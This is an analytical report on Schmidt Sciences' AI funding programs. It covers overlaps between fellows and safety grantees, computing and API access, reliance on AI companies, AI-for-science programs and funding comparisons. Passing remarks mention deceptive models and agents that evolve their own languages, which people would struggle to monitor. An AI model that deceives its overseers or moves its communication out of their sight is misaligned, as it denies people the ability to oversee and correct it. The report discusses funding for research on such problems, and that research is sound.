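The page may also omit older overlaps, because it nearly always lists only one program per person. Dan Hendrycks, Nicolas Papernot, Nika Haghtalab, Eric Wong and Chaowei Xiao are AI2050 fellows with an interest in safety, and the page labels them only as fellows. There is no evidence that any of them has a safety grant, but the label would probably look the same if one did. Song's overlap may be visible only because Schmidt Sciences had not yet added the 2025 fellows to the page under AI2050. The page lists her as a safety grantee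 and lists Surya Ganguli, another 2025 senior fellow, under a program for scientists who change fields.

The overlap may exist because Schmidt Sciences gives further support to people who have done well. Andriushchenko, Bajcsy and Tramèr fit this explanation, since all three had safety grants before they became fellows. A short grant would also be a sensible way to find out who deserves three years of support. But the order of the awards is weaker evidence than it seems, because the awardee page would tend to miss anyone who received the fellowship first. Schmidt Sciences has also never described the grants as a route into AI2050.

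The other explanation is that the money circulates within a small group. Song was a leading figure in computer security long before either award and hardly needed a trial. The Alignment Project is better evidence, because two of the four people on its advisory board, Bengio and Kolter, had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. The research agenda for the 2026 RFP also cites a paper by Cundy, a safety grantee, and Gleave, an AI2050 fellow. Some overlap is inevitable in a field with few senior researchers, even if the programs choose people independently.

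The grantees themselves don't appear to be a closed circle, since 56 of the 59 people on the safety list have no known AI2050 fellowship. The overlap is larger in the 2026 AI2050 cohort, where at least three of the 28 fellows already had safety grants. Follow-on support seems the more likely explanation for that overlap. Four Tier 2 grants of $5 million each would equal everything the safety program spent in its first two rounds, so a few large safety awards to existing fellows in 2026 would concentrate the money far more than the present overlap does.

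## Computing access and AI-for-science funding

Safety researchers need computing as well as money, because studying a large model means running it many thousands of times and sometimes retraining it. When Schmidt Sciences launched the safety grants in February 2025, it argued that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively. It arranged for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, to provide computing for the 27 first-round projects, and for OpenAI to provide access to its models. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI2050 fellow, but there is no evidence that his fellowship had anything to do with the arrangement.

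### Computing, software help and API credits

Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' 2026 safety RFP could ask for money to buy compute or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources, "subject to availability and terms". Schmidt Sciences described these resources as cutting-edge GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and ordinary processors, with large-scale storage and fast networking. Grantees could also get API credits from developers of frontier models and help from the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, through which Schmidt Sciences pays experienced engineers to build open-source research software. Schmidt Sciences offered much the same support in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

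The amount of extra computing money available to AI2050 fellows is not public. In its advertisement for fellows-in-residence, Schmidt Sciences said each could apply for up to $50,000 in compute and API credits.

Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published the size or location of its computing resources, or the rules for using them. It referred RFP applicants to the application form for details, so they may know more. Its job advertisement *Compute Infrastructure Engineer, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* describes an engineer who would manage clusters, which are groups of linked computers, and would need experience with Slurm and Kubernetes, two programs that divide a cluster's time among many users. The job is in Washington but involves up to 50 percent domestic travel, possibly because the machines are somewhere else. A second advertisement, *Compute Software Engineer, AI and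 Advanced Computing Institute*, mentions "hybrid on-prem and cloud-based resources", meaning that some machines are in a dedicated facility and others are rented over the internet. Schmidt Sciences therefore probably runs at least one cluster, or was preparing to, but it may not own the hardware.

A few dozen GPUs are enough to run and examine many smaller models, but far too few to train a frontier one. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that offers computing for biology, told applicants in 2025 that its cluster had 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs and that they had to request at least 96. Biologists could use these figures to judge whether a project was feasible before writing a proposal, whereas applicants to Schmidt Sciences can't judge this from its public calls.

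It is also unclear how the programs share the machines. Schmidt Sciences' job posting *Solutions Architect, Scientific GPU Compute* describes an adviser who would help grantees in every field get started on "a wide range of compute platforms". If all grantees use the same cluster, a safety project could have to wait for a climate model to finish running.

In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) issued guidance encouraging grantees who buy compute, GPUs or cloud AI services to consider carbon-free energy, energy efficiency, water use, and whether suppliers check for human rights problems and report publicly on sustainability. The guidance sets no minimum standards. Its list of considerations leaves out suppliers' AI safety practices, which is a little surprising from a funder of AI safety. In the same notice, Schmidt Sciences limited each lead researcher to two new proposals per open RFP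 in a calendar year and said it may use AI tools, with privacy safeguards, to help evaluate proposals.

### Dependence on AI companies

Schmidt Sciences relies on AI companies for access to their models and sometimes shares the cost of research with them. Google DeepMind and Google.org joined the June 2026 multi-agent call. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other philanthropic donors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, then took over. Any Schmidt Sciences money still in the fund was therefore managed by a group whose founders build the models that safety researchers most need to study.

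The newest connection is through an Anthropic program that gives scientists free credits for its Claude models. The company's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. Schmidt Sciences lists the announcement among its AI news, which suggests that it is one of the 20, but its role is unclear.

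This dependence could limit independent safety research. Most interpretability work requires inspecting a model's internals, which API access generally doesn't allow. The company can change or retire the model before anyone repeats an experiment. Safety researchers also try to make models misbehave, which a company's terms of use may restrict. A researcher who relies on free credits might hesitate to publish results that embarrass the provider, even without pressure from the company. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened to a Schmidt Sciences grantee.

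Suhas Mahesh, who leads the Center's AI for Science work, raised a related concern in his November 2025 slides. He asked whether academic AI research risked becoming irrelevant and how philanthropists should respond to the enormous inflow of private capital. He also asked twice how to prevent "private capture" of AI tools for science. He was discussing scientific discovery, but safety researchers have much the same problem when they can study the leading models only on their developers' terms.

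Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have answered the objection directly, and no grantee seems to have discussed it in public. Its case for working with companies is mainly that academics would otherwise have little access to the systems they want to test. It comes closer to a reply in the research agenda for the 2026 RFP, where it poses part of the problem as research questions: how evaluations can account for developers knowing more about a model than its evaluators do, and when developers have an incentive to reveal what they know.

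The terms of the multi-agent call protect grantees in some respects. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and companies can be partners but cannot lead projects. Grantees keep their intellectual property unless a grant agreement specifies otherwise. Reviewers also consider whether the problem is one that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, which should keep the money away from research that Google would do anyway. But the funders consider applications jointly, and whichever one funds a project can propose its own limitations for the award. The published terms do not mention a right to publish findings that reflect badly on a funder. I would worry less about a project funded by Schmidt Sciences than one funded by Google, but applicants don't know in advance which will fund theirs.

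Humanity AI (2026), another funder, which supports community projects, has tried to reduce this kind of dependence by giving priority to proposals that use open-weight or open-source models over closed ones. Anyone can download an open model, so researchers can inspect it and keep a copy. The 2026 safety RFP has no such preference, and one would hinder work in this field, since some of the most capable models are closed and the RFP is about their risks. Offering both API credits and compute is a reasonable compromise, because grantees can test closed models through an API and study the internals of open ones on their own machines.

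### Research that uses AI

The largest of the AI-for-science programs is the $148 million postdoctoral program, which Schmidt Futures started in 2022. It pays for young scientists in the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics to learn AI methods and apply them in their own fields. UC San Diego lists nine partner universities:

- Cornell, Chicago, Michigan and UC San Diego in the United States;
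- Toronto in Canada;
- Oxford and Imperial College London in Britain;
- Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore.

The plan was to support about 160 postdocs a year across the nine universities, and UC San Diego was to select a new cohort every year for six years. The universities run the selection themselves, so Schmidt Sciences has much less say over individual awards than it has in AI2050 or the safety grants. At Chicago, academic departments hire the postdocs, and a central office coordinates recruitment and builds partnerships with national laboratories, according to the University of Chicago's *Assistant Director for the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science*.

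The University of Toronto's *Meet U of T's newest cohort* (2026) introduces eleven postdocs. One is planning water use in the Nile and Peace River basins, another is linking black hole simulations to telescope observations, and a third is looking for materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air. None of the eleven projects is mainly about making AI safe, although a university official described the partnership with Schmidt Sciences as "cultivating safe and responsible AI research". The Accelerate Program at Cambridge has a similar purpose to the postdoctoral program.

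The Center's newer science funding is more experimental. Two calls closed on April 30, 2026. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026), one offered awards of up to $500,000 for using AI to predict how materials behave at scales that matter for technology, and the other offered $50,000 to $750,000 for alternatives to GPUs. They appear to be the first calls from the explorations in scientific simulation and post-transistor hardware.

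Mahesh explained in slides why simulation is attractive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from a public archive of protein structures that scientists built from roughly 100,000 experiments. Few other fields have a comparable archive. Experiments on that scale are very expensive, and for some systems, such as catalyst surfaces, good experimental data cannot be gathered at all. Simulations could provide some of the missing data, but the theory behind them is often weak too. Mahesh asked whether AI could help where theory is immature, and whether it could make predictions as accurate as experiments.

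The hardware call is for machines fundamentally different from today's processors, along with methods for training and running AI on them. These machines can be noisy, imprecise and prone to drift, so software designed for GPUs may not work well on them. Schmidt Sciences wanted evidence that the machines could solve substantial real problems, and said compelling results might lead to a much larger investment. The Center puts the call under AI for Science, although the research is on computing for AI rather than the use of AI in science.

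The AI Agents pilot is harder to classify. Schmidt Sciences advertised for a program scientist to manage the pilot's strategy and budget, build agents, and develop ideas for other programs. Approved ideas begin as small explorations called "seedlings", with their own criteria for success. The Center's earlier interest in how agents communicate continues. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences published an article on agents that evolve their own languages, written by a staff member with a computer scientist and Simon Kirby of Edinburgh, who studies the evolution of human language. The subject interests linguists and also matters for safety, because people would struggle to monitor agents whose messages they couldn't read.

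The other two programs are smaller. The humanities institute funds teams that develop and apply AI in archaeology, history, literature and related fields. Its December 2025 awards went to as many as 23 teams, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards $11m for AI in Humanities Research* (2025). For 2026, Schmidt Sciences planned another 15 to 25 awards of $100,000 to $800,000. AI at Work pays social scientists to study how AI tools affect the workplace.

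### Comparing the sums

The announced figures cover very different things, so the table gives the basis of each.

| Funding | Announced sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Science postdocs | $148 million | Whole program, at nine universities |
| AI for modeling materials | Up to $500,000 | One award |
| Alternatives to GPUs | $50,000 to $750,000 | One award |
| Safety grants, first round | $10 million | One round, 27 projects |
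| Safety grants, second round | Up to $500,000 | One award; 20 projects |
| Safety grants, 2026 RFP | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | One award |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million | One round, shared by several funders |
| AI2050 | $125 million | Five-year pledge covering both subjects and others |

The 15-fold difference between the first and fourth rows overstates how much more Schmidt Sciences spends on AI for science than on safety, because it compares a program lasting at least six years with a single round of grants. Spread over six years, the postdoctoral program costs about $25 million a year, the same as the AI2050 pledge. The first two safety rounds together cost $20 million at most, and probably less. Ohio State reports that one of its researchers received $92,364, far below the maximum, for work on safety at inference time, the subject of the second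 round.

The gap could close in 2026. Five Tier 2 safety grants of $5 million each would match a year of funding for the postdoctoral program, but Schmidt Sciences has not announced how many Tier 2 grants it made. If the program supports 160 postdocs a year for six years, it has about $154,000 per postdoc per year, almost exactly the estimate for an early-career AI2050 fellow. That money has to cover a postdoc's salary and training, while a large safety grant can pay for a whole team.

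Both sides of the comparison are incomplete. Some AI2050 fellows work on science and others on safety, and Schmidt Sciences' astrophysics center does its own work on AI in astronomy. The $10 million for the first safety round probably excludes the value of the computing and model access that came with it. Multi-year totals are also uncertain. Schmidt Sciences said in its multi-agent call that it pays for large projects one year at a time and that later payments depend on progress.

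### Where science and safety meet

The clearest shared problem is how to evaluate AI agents that do research. Mahesh asked what evaluations should look like for "agentic science", in which agents plan and carry out parts of the work, and how people could trust science produced by swarms of agents. The safety agenda calls for tests that predict behavior in real use, and lists scientific research, healthcare and education as examples of real settings. Such tests would help chemists decide whether to rely on an agent's result and help safety researchers look for deception.

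At least two researchers Schmidt Sciences funds already do work close to this problem, though neither is known to have a safety grant. Jiaru Bai, one of the Toronto postdocs, is building a system that makes more of the decisions in laboratory experiments by itself, and Akari Asai's AI2050 project is about agents that weigh scientific claims against evidence.

Most of the AI-for-science and safety work doesn't overlap in this way. Mapping the Milky Way or forecasting river flow has little to do with supervising superhuman systems or detecting deceptive models. The two kinds of work are also in some tension, because cheaper hardware and more capable research agents could speed up the AI progress that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

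A few people are involved in both AI2050 and the science programs. The philosopher David Danks, a 2026 senior fellow, was named to the advisory committee of the postdoctoral program at UC San Diego, where he was to lead discussions of research ethics and fairness. Chris Maddison, a 2026 early-career fellow, helps supervise a Toronto postdoc who is using explainable AI in quantum chemistry.

No comparable link to the safety grants is apparent. The safety agenda mentions scientific discovery as a benefit of trustworthy AI, but Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have assigned any science program to test safety methods or asked safety grantees to evaluate the tools its scientists build. The documented connections are administrative, such as shared staff and a shared computing adviser.
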